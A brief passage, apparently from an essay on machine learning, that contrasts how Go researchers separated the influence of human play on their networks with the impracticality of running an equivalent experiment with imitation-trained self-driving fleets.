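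In Go, Silver and colleagues could separate these influences by comparing networks trained with and without human moves. An equivalent test on the road would require deploying a fleet trained only to imitate human drivers and counting its crashes.
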